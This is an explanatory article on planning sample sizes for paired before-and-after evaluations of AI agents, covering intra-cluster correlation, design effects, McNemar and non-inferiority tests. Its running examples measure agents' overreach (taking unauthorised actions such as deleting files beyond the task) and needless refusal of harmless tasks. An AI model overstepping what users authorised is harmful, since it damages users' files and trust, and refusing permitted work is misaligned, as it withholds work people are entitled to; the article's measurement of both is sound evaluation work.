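# Sample-size planning for paired evaluations of AI agents: scenarios, repeated runs and pilot studies

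## What a paired agent evaluation measures, and why repeated runs are not independent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and send requests on a user's behalf. A paired evaluation runs two versions of an agent, before and after some change, on the same test situations and compares how often each version shows a given behaviour. The change may be a new underlying model, a reworded prompt or an added safeguard. The evaluation's planners have to decide how many situations to build and how many times to run each one. Extra runs cannot easily make up for having too few situations.

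The examples here use the refusal rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent declines the task, and the overreach rate, which is the share of runs in which it takes at least one action the user did not authorise. *SNARE* (2026), which generates tests for coding agents, describes overreach as a failure on harmless requests, in which the agent completes the stated task but also takes unauthorised actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overreach as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. That paper also reports a paired comparison between two variants of each prompt, identical except that one includes a block stating what the user consents to. Removing the block raised the overreach rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1% on paired scenarios.

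In a hypothetical example, the developers of a coding agent believe that it overreaches in 20% of runs, and they have built a safeguard that should reduce the rate to 10%. Version A is the agent without the safeguard, and version B is the agent with it. A scenario is a fixed test situation (prompt, files, tools and scoring rule) that both versions face. One scenario might ask the agent to clear old logs from a folder that also holds a database backup, and score 1 if the agent deletes anything except logs and 0 otherwise. A run is one execution of the agent on one scenario. The number of repeats, r, is the number of runs of each version on each scenario. The developers write 30 scenarios and choose r = 10, which gives 300 runs of each version.

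Even if the safeguard did nothing, the two measured rates would differ a little by chance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability of concluding that the rate changed when it did not. Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a stated size. The same design might have high power for a fall from 20% to 5% and very little for a fall from 20% to 18%. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a design detects at the chosen power, often 80%. The developers need a design whose minimum detectable change is 10 percentage points or less.

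### Why 300 runs are not 300 observations

Each version has some probability of overreaching on a given scenario, which we call its scenario propensity. We can't observe this probability directly, but suppose version A's propensities are as follows.

| Version A overreaches | Scenarios | Propensity p | Expected overreaches | Variance within a scenario, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 3 | 1.0 | 30 of 30 runs | 0 |
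| sometimes | 15 | 0.2 | 30 of 150 runs | 0.16 |
| never | 12 | 0 | 0 of 120 runs | 0 |
| all scenarios | 30 | 0.2 (mean) | 60 of 300 runs | 0.08 (mean) |

The overall rate is 20%, as the developers believed, but half of the overreaches come from three scenarios. In those three, the second to tenth runs only repeated the result of the first. The same is true of the scenarios where version A never overreaches, which account for 120 runs.

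If we run a randomly chosen scenario twice and the first run overreaches, the second has a 60% chance of overreaching too, three times the average rate. This is because, given the first result, there is a 50% chance that the scenario is one of the three bad ones. Runs of the same scenario are therefore correlated, even though each starts from a clean environment and has no access to the others.

The intra-cluster correlation (ICC, written ρ) puts a number on the resemblance. A single run on a randomly chosen scenario is a 0/1 outcome with mean 0.2, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. That variance has two parts:

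- the between-scenario part, which is the variance of the propensities themselves, here 0.08;
- the within-scenario part, which is the average of p(1 − p), also 0.08 here.

The ICC is the between-scenario share of the total variance, so ρ = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5. If every scenario had the same propensity, ρ would be 0 and repeats would be as informative as new scenarios. Repeats would add nothing if each scenario's propensity were either 0 or 1, because ρ would then be 1. Estimating the ICC requires a pilot with repeats, since a single 0 or 1 per scenario isn't enough to separate between-scenario variance from within-scenario variance.

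Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, interpret the two parts as task difficulty and agent inconsistency, and they want to see a higher ICC before trusting an improvement in accuracy. For sample-size planning, a high ICC is a disadvantage because each repeated run adds less information. The ICC also depends on the scenarios as well as the agent. Adding more scenarios whose outcome is certain raises the ICC even if the agent is unchanged.

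The cost in precision follows in two steps. The average of r runs on one scenario has variance equal to the between-scenario part plus the within-scenario part divided by r. Average that over n scenarios, write the parts in terms of ρ, and the variance of one version's measured rate comes out as

variance = [rate × (1 − rate) / (n × r)] × [1 + (r − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance that n × r independent runs would give. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. In the invented case the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 / 5.5). An analyst who pools all 300 runs as if they were independent would report 20% with a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points. The correct interval is about ±10.6 points if the claim is about scenarios of this kind in general.

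The same factor is standard in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as hospitals or classrooms, to a treatment. These trials tend to have large groups and small correlations. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, collected 34 ICCs from 16 stroke-related trials, most of them below 0.1. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* reports a range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes. In its example, an ICC of 0.05 with 20 learners per group gives a design effect of 1.95.

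Repeated runs of a language model are the opposite case, with few runs per group and a high correlation. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. These were single-turn coding tasks at a low sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), so the figures do not transfer directly to overreach by agents. They do suggest that ρ = 0.5 is not too high an assumption.

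### What pairing removes

The design effect of 5.5 applies to version A's rate on its own. The developers care about the difference between A and B, and using the same scenarios for both versions helps because shared effects cancel. If the folder containing the backup leads both versions to overreach more often than usual, the increase they share disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other.

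How much drops out depends on the propensities p_A and p_B. Across scenarios,

Var(p_A − p_B) = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B).

The left-hand side is the effect variance τ², which measures how much the true change from A to B varies between scenarios. If the developers had tested version B on 30 different scenarios, the covariance term would be missing, and the variance of the measured difference would include the full between-scenario variance of both versions. Pairing therefore helps more when the cross-version correlation κ, the correlation between p_A and p_B across scenarios, is higher. The measured difference also includes run noise w, the within-scenario variance summed over the two versions. With r repeats on n shared scenarios, its variance is (τ² + w/r) / n.

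A safeguard can lower the average propensity from 20% to 10% by halving it in every scenario, or by eliminating it in the three worst scenarios and leaving the rest unchanged. The table below compares these two cases for the same 30 scenarios and 10 repeats, using normal approximations for the intervals.

| | Safeguard halves every propensity | Safeguard cures only the three worst scenarios |
|---|---|---|
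| Propensity of version B where A always overreaches | 0.5 | 0 |
| Propensity of version B where A sometimes overreaches | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rate of version B | 10% | 10% |
| Cross-version correlation κ | 1 | 0 |
| Effect variance τ² | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 95% interval for the change, separate scenarios | ±12.1 points | ±11.7 points |
| 95% interval for the change, shared scenarios | ±6.7 points | ±11.7 points |

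The raw rates are 20% and 10% with either safeguard. Pairing nearly halves the interval for the halving safeguard, and the interval around the measured 10-point fall excludes zero. For the safeguard that works on only three scenarios, pairing does not narrow the interval, and the same measured fall is compatible with no change in the wider population.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) state in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that when all agents on a leaderboard face the same tasks with the same weights, difficulty shared equally by all agents cancels from a comparison, but an advantage that depends on the task does not. For overreach, some of that dependence is unavoidable because a safeguard cannot lower the rate on a scenario where version A never overreached. τ² will therefore be above zero for nearly any safeguard that works.

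κ has to be estimated from data. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular benchmarks. The correlation is probably higher for two versions of one agent, which have more in common than two rival models, but the right-hand column shows how a narrowly effective safeguard can remove it.

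### These scenarios, or scenarios like them

The intervals so far apply to scenarios in general, so they allow for the different results the developers might have found with another 30 scenarios of the same kind. The developers could instead ask only about these 30. The propensities are then fixed, so the spread between scenarios is no longer a source of error and only the run noise remains. For the safeguard that fixes three scenarios, the interval for the change shrinks from ±11.7 points to about ±4.5. Its success on these 30 scenarios is beyond reasonable doubt, but its success elsewhere depends on how common scenarios like those three are. Another draw of 30 might easily contain one such scenario, or six.

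*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction. It calls performance on the included questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Pooling all runs as if they were independent gives the wrong interval for both targets. In Zhou and colleagues' coding data, the pooled interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for a claim about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for a claim about the fixed set (medians across models). In the invented case, Version A's pooled interval of ±4.5 points is also too wide for these 30 scenarios, where ±3.2 is correct, and too narrow for the population, where ±10.6 is correct.

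The fixed target suits a regression suite, which checks whether a recent change altered behaviour on known cases. A decision to release the safeguard to users needs the sampled target, because users will bring situations that are not among the test scenarios. Besides widening the interval, the sampled target requires the assumption that the scenarios are something like a random draw, and test authors seldom choose scenarios at random. Zhou and colleagues, who took the most recent problems from a public site, call it an idealisation to treat their own data as a sample from a population. Hardy and colleagues add that generalising to more tasks of a benchmark's kind does not establish that the benchmark represents real-world use.

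Scenarios can also resemble each other, which further weakens the assumption of independence. A scenario family is a set of scenarios built from one template, seed or environment. *SNARE*, for example, assembles its pool of 1,000 scenarios from libraries that include only 24 archetypes of overreach, so many scenarios must share an archetype. Reading-comprehension tests such as DROP have the same structure, with several questions per passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on DROP grew from 0.44 to 1.34 once he accounted for the shared passages. Where families exist, the number of families limits precision much as the number of scenarios does in the table of 300 runs.

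### Where the ideas come from

The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling* for the loss of precision when interviewers question several people in one household or district instead of spreading their interviews more widely. He also defined the effective sample size, calculated by the division that reduced 300 runs to 55. Medical researchers took up the formula as cluster-randomised trials spread from the 1980s onwards. A hospital in such a trial usually receives only one of the treatments, while every scenario in a paired agent evaluation is run with both versions, which is an advantage for the agent's developers.

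Psychologists arrived at the variance split through work on educational testing. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a test as a sample of the questions, raters and occasions that the examiner might have used. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies the theory to AI benchmarks. It keeps the original two-stage procedure of estimating the variance from each source, then using those estimates to decide how many questions and raters the next test needs. A pilot study followed by a sample-size calculation is the same procedure applied to scenarios and repeated runs.

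Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, combined these ideas for language models in his 2024 paper. He treats the questions of an evaluation as draws from an unseen super-population, splits the variance of a score into the two parts described above, and recommends that analysts work with the difference on each question. His sample-size formula uses τ², the run noise of each version, the significance level, the power and the minimum detectable change. Miller wrote for question-and-answer benchmarks, which often have thousands of questions. His worked example requires 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, and few teams that have to build files, tools and a scoring rule for every scenario will have nearly that many.

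## How many scenarios a chosen power requires

The developers have 30 scenarios, ten repeats and a safeguard that should cut overreach from 20% to 10%. Whether that design is large enough depends on how much the measured change would vary if they repeated the whole evaluation with new scenarios and runs.

### From variance to sample size

The previous section gave the variance of the measured change, which follows from looking at one scenario at a time. The difference between the two versions' averages is the true difference in propensity, with variance τ², plus noise that is uncorrelated with it and has an average variance of w/r. The two variances add, so the mean over n independent scenarios has

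Var(mean change) = (τ² + w/r) / n.

Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only the second. The derivation assumes that the scenarios are independent draws. Scenario families violate this assumption, and Miller gives a version of the variance that sums over families. The derivation also assumes that no run affects another, which a file left behind by an earlier run would violate.

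The standard error (SE) is the square root of this variance. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a change when the measured change is more than 1.96 SE from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 SE, about half of all evaluations would fall short of the threshold and the power would be 50%. For 80% power the true change has to lie another 0.84 SE beyond the threshold. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for n gives

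n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (τ² + w/r) / δ²,

where δ is the change to detect, α the significance level, 1 − β the power, and the z values are points of the normal distribution. The squared sum is 7.85 for 5% and 80%, and 10.5 for 5% and 90%. Miller's formula is the same except that A and B may have different numbers of repeats, in which case each version's run noise has its own divisor. Read the other way, the minimum detectable change at 80% power is 2.80 × √((τ² + w/r)/n).

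For the developers' case, suppose the ICC is 0.5 in both versions and the cross-version correlation κ is 0.8. The inputs follow in four steps:

- The between-scenario variance is 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for A and 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 for B.
- The covariance of the propensities is 0.8 × √(0.08 × 0.045) = 0.048.
- The effect variance is τ² = 0.08 + 0.045 − 2 × 0.048 = 0.029.
- The run noise is w = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125, because an ICC of 0.5 splits each version's variance equally.

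With one run per version on each scenario, n = 7.85 × 0.154 / 0.01, or 121 scenarios. Without pairing, each version would need 197 scenarios of its own, so the developers would have to write 394. Their actual design of 30 scenarios and ten repeats has a minimum detectable change of 10.4 points and about 77% power for the change they expect. Three more scenarios would raise the power to 80%.

Smaller changes require many more scenarios. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% under the same assumptions, the developers would need 544 scenarios at one run per version. Halving δ alone quadruples n, and the variance also rises slightly because 15% is closer to 50% than 10% is.

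Pairing can reduce the number of tasks required by more than it does here. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that program inside a game engine, the minimum detectable change with 84 tasks is 9.2 points for the median pair of models when the analysis uses the pairing and 18.3 points when it ignores it. An unpaired comparison would need about four times as many tasks to match the paired precision. The gain depends on which models are compared, and the paired minimum detectable change ranges from 6.2 to 11.7 points across the 78 pairs.

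### Why the ICC alone does not settle the number

A planner who knows only how strongly one version's runs resemble each other does not yet have τ². If the two versions have about the same rate p and the same ICC, then

τ² = 2ρp(1 − p)(1 − κ) and w = 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p).

Using the average rate of 15% for both versions in the worked case also gives 121 scenarios, so the approximation is good enough for a first plan. The next table varies only κ, keeping the rates at 20% and 10% and the ICC at 0.5.

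| Cross-version correlation κ | Effect variance τ² | Scenarios needed, one run per version | Scenarios needed, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 112 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 0.029 | 121 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 150 | 71 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 197 | 118 |

A wrong guess at κ throws off the required number of scenarios more when there are repeats, because repeats reduce the run noise and τ² then makes up most of the remaining variance. The two invented safeguards from the previous section show this more clearly, since version A is identical in both and B's rate is 10% in both. At ten repeats, the safeguard that halves every propensity needs 28 scenarios, while the one that fixes only the three worst needs 84.

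Medical researchers encountered this problem in cluster-crossover trials, where each hospital uses both treatments in different periods. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) gives a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη, where m is the number of patients per hospital and period, and η is the correlation between patients in the same hospital but different periods. Replacing m with r and η with ρκ gives the ratio of the paired variance above to the variance of independent runs. In the paper's intensive-care example, ρ is 0.038. The trial needs 27 units if η is 0.032 (κ of about 0.84), but 77 if η is 0.010 (κ of about 0.26), which is more than the 37 tertiary units in Australia and New Zealand.

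Arnup and colleagues pass on two rules of thumb for planners without data, which are to set η at 0.5ρ or 0.8ρ. Their own data gave ratios of 0.7 and 0.8. These figures need checking before they are used for agents, because a hospital's stability over a year has no bearing on κ in an agent evaluation. Outcomes in an intensive care unit differ between periods because staff and policies change, whereas κ falls because the safeguard works on some scenarios and not on others.

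The formulas also qualify the earlier point that a high ICC is a disadvantage. With one run per version, the variance of one scenario's difference is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρκ), so a higher ICC *reduces* the number of scenarios as long as κ is positive, because pairing can cancel more of the variance. With many repeats, the ICC raises the number. The switch comes at r = 1/(1 − κ), which is five repeats when κ is 0.8, and at exactly that point the ICC makes no difference. (How to choose r is the subject of the next section.)

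*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) shows how a missing covariance estimate limits the effects a study can plan to detect. It plans paired comparisons of agent runs on 288 states from 144 tasks, with three repetitions per arm and an ICC of about 0.2. Because it has no estimate of the correlation between arms, it assumes zero and calculates a minimum detectable effect of 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft claimed 4 to 5 points, but the revised plan withdraws that claim because the formula does not support it. Its 5-point equivalence margins would need about 1,500 effective pairs, or a pilot estimate of the covariance.

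### One run per scenario is McNemar's design

When each version runs once on each scenario, only four results are possible. Their expected shares in the worked case are as follows.

| | B overreaches | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A overreaches | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| A does not | 3.2% | 76.8% |

The first cell is the product of the average rates plus the covariance, 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.048, and the others follow by subtraction from the totals. The measured change comes only from the discordant pairs, which are the 13.2% of scenarios on which A alone overreaches and the 3.2% on which B alone does.

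Quinn McNemar's test of 1947 uses only these pairs. With b and c as the two discordant counts, its statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a change is significant at the 5% level when this exceeds 3.84. The variance of one scenario's difference is the sum of the discordant shares minus the squared change, 0.164 − 0.01 = 0.154, which equals τ² + w. A planner who can guess the discordant shares can therefore calculate how many scenarios a one-run evaluation needs without knowing ρ or κ. The same shares don't help with planning repeated runs, because they cannot separate τ² from w.

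Of the 121 scenarios, the developers should expect about 16 on which only A overreaches and 4 on which only B does. The comparison depends on these 20 or so scenarios, and published formulas differ somewhat in how they handle so few. A dental trial protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, uses a standard variant that multiplies 1.96 by the standard deviation under no change and 0.84 by the standard deviation under the expected change. That variant gives 127 scenarios here. Miettinen's formula, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* presents for experiments on perception, gives 114. That tutorial does not identify any one approach as the right one, and with inputs as uncertain as κ, the difference hardly matters.

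The choice of test matters about as much. The tutorial prefers the exact version of McNemar's test, which computes the p-value from the binomial distribution. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional test has considerably less power than the ordinary one. The "mid-p" version, which is less strict than the exact test, needs at most three more pairs than the ordinary test. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluations (Chandrahas, 2026), automatically uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. With 121 scenarios there would usually be fewer than 25, and the developers' power would be closer to 75% than 80%.

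The exact test also sets a floor on what a small evaluation can detect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that it needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to reach significance. On 60 tasks that is a measured change of 10 points. A method that truly improved 5% of the tasks and harmed none would produce a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it with 80% power would take 157 tasks. The normal formula gives 150 for the same case. (The simulations in a later section cover rare behaviour, where the approximation is less reliable.)

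*SafeStart* (2026) is a safety evaluation of this type, though it tests chat models rather than agents. It compares models before and after a change that saves computation by activating fewer of a model's "expert" subnetworks, using 472 harmful requests with one response each. The discordant pairs are the requests whose response flips from safe to harmful or back. The models use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word and should make reruns identical. But rerunning the unchanged models with the requests in shuffled order produced net changes of up to 2.75 points. This run noise was small, but measuring it takes more than one run per version.

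### Repeats are not new pairs

Suppose the developers know they need about 121 pairs but have the budget to write only 24 scenarios. They run each version five times on each scenario, pair the first run of A with the first run of B and so on, and count 120 pairs. The true variance of the mean change is (0.029 + 0.125/5)/24 = 0.00225, so the standard error is 4.7 points. A true fall of 10 points is 2.11 standard errors, just past the threshold of 1.96, so the power is about 56%.

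The design effect for paired differences is 1 + (r − 1) × τ²/(τ² + w), where r is the number of repeats per scenario, τ² is the variance between scenarios and w is the variance within a scenario. Here it is 1.75, so the 120 pairs give as much information as 68 independent pairs. With five repeats per scenario, the developers need 43 scenarios for 80% power.

If they also *analyse* the 120 pairs as independent, they will get too many false positives too. For a safeguard that raises overreach on some scenarios and lowers it on others, with no change on average and the same variances, the test would give a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Mustahsan and colleagues avoid this by analysing each task's average over its trials, which is also the right unit of analysis for agents here.

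Correcting the pair count with the single-version design effect from the previous section would be just as wrong. At an ICC of 0.5 and five repeats, that design effect is 3, which leads to 73 scenarios when 43 are enough.

The signal-detection tutorial defines the effective sample size as the number of participants multiplied by the number of pairs each participant judges, the same way of counting that misled the developers. For agents, with scenarios in place of participants, this definition holds only if τ² is zero, which is hardly possible for a safeguard that works.

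*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) documents a mistake in its own planning. Based on a pilot of 42 pairs, its power calculation gave a requirement of 55 pairs per model to detect a difference in score and 92 to detect one in correctness. The study had 36 tasks, treated that number as fixed, and planned to reach the required number of pairs by repeating runs on each task. The calculation gave two replicates per task, and the study ran 13, for 468 pairs per model. The design effect of the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, 468 pairs are equivalent to about 38 independent pairs, barely more than the number of tasks. The paper concludes that the planned power does not apply to its tests, whose power depends on 36 tasks "which no calculation sized".

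*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, compared two systems on 60 multi-session scenarios with three random seeds each, and correctly planned its analysis around 60 clusters, not 180 pairs. The systems' results differed in 36 seed-level comparisons, of which one system won 21 and the other 15. The clustered test gave a p-value of 0.52.

### The factor of two in calculator output

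A shortcut that many planners will use can give only half the sample size they need. They take the result of an ordinary power calculator, which assumes two independent groups, and multiply it by (1 − ρ) to adjust for pairing, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' outcomes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows the error with an example in which the accuracies are 65% and 60% and ρ is 0.30. The variance of the paired difference is 0.2275 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.30 × √(0.2275 × 0.24) = 0.327, and the correct number of items is 1,028. The shortcut multiplies a per-arm figure of 736 by 0.7 and gives 515.

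The figure of 736 mistakenly includes the sampling variance of only one of the two rates. Both rates contribute variance to the difference between them, so the figure should be twice as large before the adjustment for pairing. Half the required sample gives about 51% power instead of 80%, whatever the rates are.

Kotawala reports that three common tools give 736 per arm: the formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr. The Python package statsmodels returns 1,471 per arm, which the same adjustment turns into 1,030. His attribution to the three tools needs checking, because an unpaired comparison of 65% with 60% requires about 1,470 items per arm before any adjustment. Planners can check their own calculator by entering 65% and 60%. If the answer is near 1,470, multiplying by (1 − ρ) is safe, but if it is near 736, they have to double it first.

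The symbol ρ also has different meanings in different sources. In Kotawala's paper, it is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes on the same item, not the ICC or κ. When both versions have the same ICC, ρ equals the ICC times κ, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the developers' case. Multiplying the unpaired 197 by 1 − ρ = 0.6 gives 118 scenarios, close to the correct 121. Mistakenly using the ICC instead of ρ gives 99 scenarios, and using κ gives 40, a design with 36% power. In the power simulation in Chandrahas's library, ρ is the share of items whose results are linked through shared difficulty. He advises treating that setting as indicative.

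Miller's formula is for paired data, since it subtracts the covariance, although Kotawala describes it as a formula for unpaired data. With one run per version and a binary score, it is identical to Kotawala's formula.

### Testing refusal and overreach together

An agent that declines every task never overreaches, so a fall in the overreach rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues similarly that, for chat models, measuring only refusal or only harmful output makes it hard to tell a well-calibrated model from one that is safe because it refuses too much.

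With two tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 10%. The simplest remedy is to test each rate at 2.5%. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.24 and the squared sum from 7.85 to 9.51, so each test needs about 21% more scenarios. In the worked case, the overreach test needs 147 scenarios instead of 121. The correction is valid however the two outcomes are related, and they are related here because a run that ends in an immediate refusal cannot also overreach.

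The refusal rate has its own τ², w and δ, so it needs its own sample-size calculation. If both rates are measured on the same scenarios, the larger of the two results sets the number of scenarios. One set may be enough for overreach and needless refusal, since both can occur on harmless tasks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measures needless refusals on benign prompts and harmful compliance on toxic ones, and a comparison of that kind needs a separate sample size for each set.

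Testing each rate at 2.5% suits developers who would report a change in either one as a finding. If they will release the safeguard only when *both* tests succeed, they can leave each test at 5%, since a false release would require a test to succeed by chance on a criterion the safeguard doesn't meet. However, requiring both successes lowers the power. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Planning each test for 90% power guarantees at least 80% for the pair, and raises the number of scenarios needed for overreach from 121 to 162.

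### Showing that a rate has not risen

For refusals, the developers probably want to show that the safeguard has *not* made things worse. A non-significant difference does not show this, because an evaluation with very few scenarios will nearly always produce one. They need a non-inferiority test, in which they choose a margin M in advance, the largest rise they would accept, and try to reject the hypothesis that the true rise is M or more. The test succeeds when the upper confidence limit for the rise lies below M. The sample size is

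n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × (τ² + w/r) / (M − Δ)²,

where Δ is the rise that the developers actually expect. The test is one-sided, so at the 5% level 1.645 replaces 1.96, and the squared sum is 6.18.

Suppose both versions refuse 10% of tasks, the ICC and κ are again 0.5 and 0.8, and the margin M is 5 points. Then τ² is 0.018 and w is 0.09, and the evaluation needs 268 scenarios with one run per version, or 90 with five repeats. The stricter one-sided level of 2.5% would raise the 268 to 340. If the safeguard is expected to raise refusals from 10% to 12%, the expected difference is only 3 points below the margin, and the 268 rises to 808.

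The developers' release rule might then require that overreach falls and that refusals rise by less than 5 points. The sample size depends on the refusal test because it requires more scenarios. With 268 scenarios, the overreach test has nearly 99% power, so the chance of passing both tests is about 79%. There is therefore little reason to plan each test for 90% power.

*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Nam as the standard choice when each version runs once per scenario. Nam's test computes the variance as if the true rise were exactly the margin M, and it reduces to McNemar's test when M is zero. With Nam's test, the refusal example needs 292 scenarios instead of 268. The dental protocol adds M to one of the discordant shares, which is more cautious still and gives 389.

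Hengelbrock and colleagues mainly address pairs in which one outcome is missing, a common problem when agent runs crash or time out. Their method recovers some power from the incomplete pairs, as long as the chance of a missing result does not depend on what the result would have been. Evaluations of overreach may well violate that condition, because an agent that deletes the wrong files can also crash its environment.

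*Stateful CARS* (2026) uses too few tasks for its margin. It tests on 15 tasks whether a guard that rejects some of an agent's actions keeps task success within 10 points of the original. Four of the six variants fail only because the interval is wider than the margin. Two variants of the same configuration move the success measure by 13.3 points in opposite directions. The paper claims no benefit and estimates that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

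An equivalence test applies the same idea in both directions, checking whether the change lies between −M and +M. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set M at 5 points and compared models on 635 paired rules, with one greedy run each. One model passed against its reference, a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 passed only at 7 points, and another model's best configuration passed only at 12. Low power can cause a failure in such a test but not a pass, so it may explain why two comparisons failed at 5 points. The paper instead considers low power as an explanation for the pass, and takes the mixed results as evidence that the pass reflects real parity. Some margin will always be wide enough for the data to pass, so developers have to fix theirs before the first run.

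McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, list the margin among the items that trialists should report with a sample-size calculation, along with the power, the assumed correlations within and between periods, and any allowance for several primary outcomes. They also ask for a sensitivity analysis, which for the developers could be as short as the table of κ above, recalculated for the refusal margin.

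## When further repeats stop paying

The refusal test in the developers' release rule needs 268 scenarios with one run per version, or 90 with five repeats. Repeats can therefore replace some scenarios, which helps a team that writes its scenarios by hand. But each further repeat replaces fewer scenarios than the one before, and below a certain number of scenarios, no number of repeats is enough.

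### The variance floor

As r grows, the variance of the measured change, (τ² + w/r)/n, falls towards τ²/n but never below it. Even with a million runs on each of 30 scenarios, the developers would be unsure of the average change across all the scenarios they might have written. Only more scenarios can reduce that uncertainty.

The table lists the designs with 80% power to detect a fall in overreach from 20% to 10%, again with an ICC of 0.5 and a κ of 0.8.

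| Repeats r | Variance per scenario, τ² + w/r | Scenarios needed | Runs, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 121 | 242 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 72 | 288 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 56 | 336 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 43 | 430 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 33 | 660 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 28 | 1,120 |
| no limit | 0.029 | 23 | no limit |

Going from one repeat to two reduces the number of scenarios needed by 49 and adds only 46 runs, while going from ten to 20 reduces it by five and adds 460 runs. With 22 scenarios or fewer, no number of repeats gives 80% power, and with 20 scenarios the power never exceeds 75%. With slightly more than 22 scenarios, 80% power is possible but impractical, since 24 scenarios would need 80 repeats, or 3,840 runs.

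A useful landmark is r = w/τ², where the remaining run noise equals the floor. Here that is 0.125/0.029, or 4.3 repeats. All later repeats together can at most halve the variance, which lowers the minimum detectable change by at most 29%. (How large w/τ² is in real benchmark results is the subject of a later section.)

Miller gives a similar rule for a single model: drawing more samples per question has little effect once the run noise divided by the number of samples is far below the variance between questions. In his example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one sample per question, two samples cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

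His paired example has 198 questions, and going from one sample to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures contain an arithmetic slip. Two evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 have an effect variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, so the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8 points, with a floor of 5.7. (The same slip affects the 969 questions in his sample-size example, which should be 727.)

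Lowering the sampling temperature can remove run noise without repeats, but Miller advises against it because it can turn that noise into variance between questions. If the probability of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, then at temperature zero the agent always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. This removes the run noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also changes the agent under test, and developers want to measure the agent their users will get.

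### One repeat is best when scenarios are free

Suppose the developers can afford R runs of each version and can have as many scenarios as they like at no cost. With r repeats they can use n = R/r scenarios, and the variance becomes

τ²/n + w/(n × r) = τ²r/R + w/R.

The run-noise term w/R is the same for every design that uses all R runs. The other term grows in proportion to r, so the variance is smallest when r = 1.

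Mustahsan and colleagues make the same argument for the accuracy of one agent. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks, and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

The test is still valid with a single repeat, because the spread of the n differences includes the run noise. But as with McNemar's design, the results don't give separate values of τ² and w for planning the next evaluation.

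### The same limit in medicine and psychology

Planners of cluster-randomised trials often can't add hospitals or villages but can recruit more people in each. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, show that power then levels off below 100% as clusters grow. With 15 clusters per arm and an ICC of 0.05, the power to detect a rise from 40% to 50% can't exceed about 62%, however large the clusters are.

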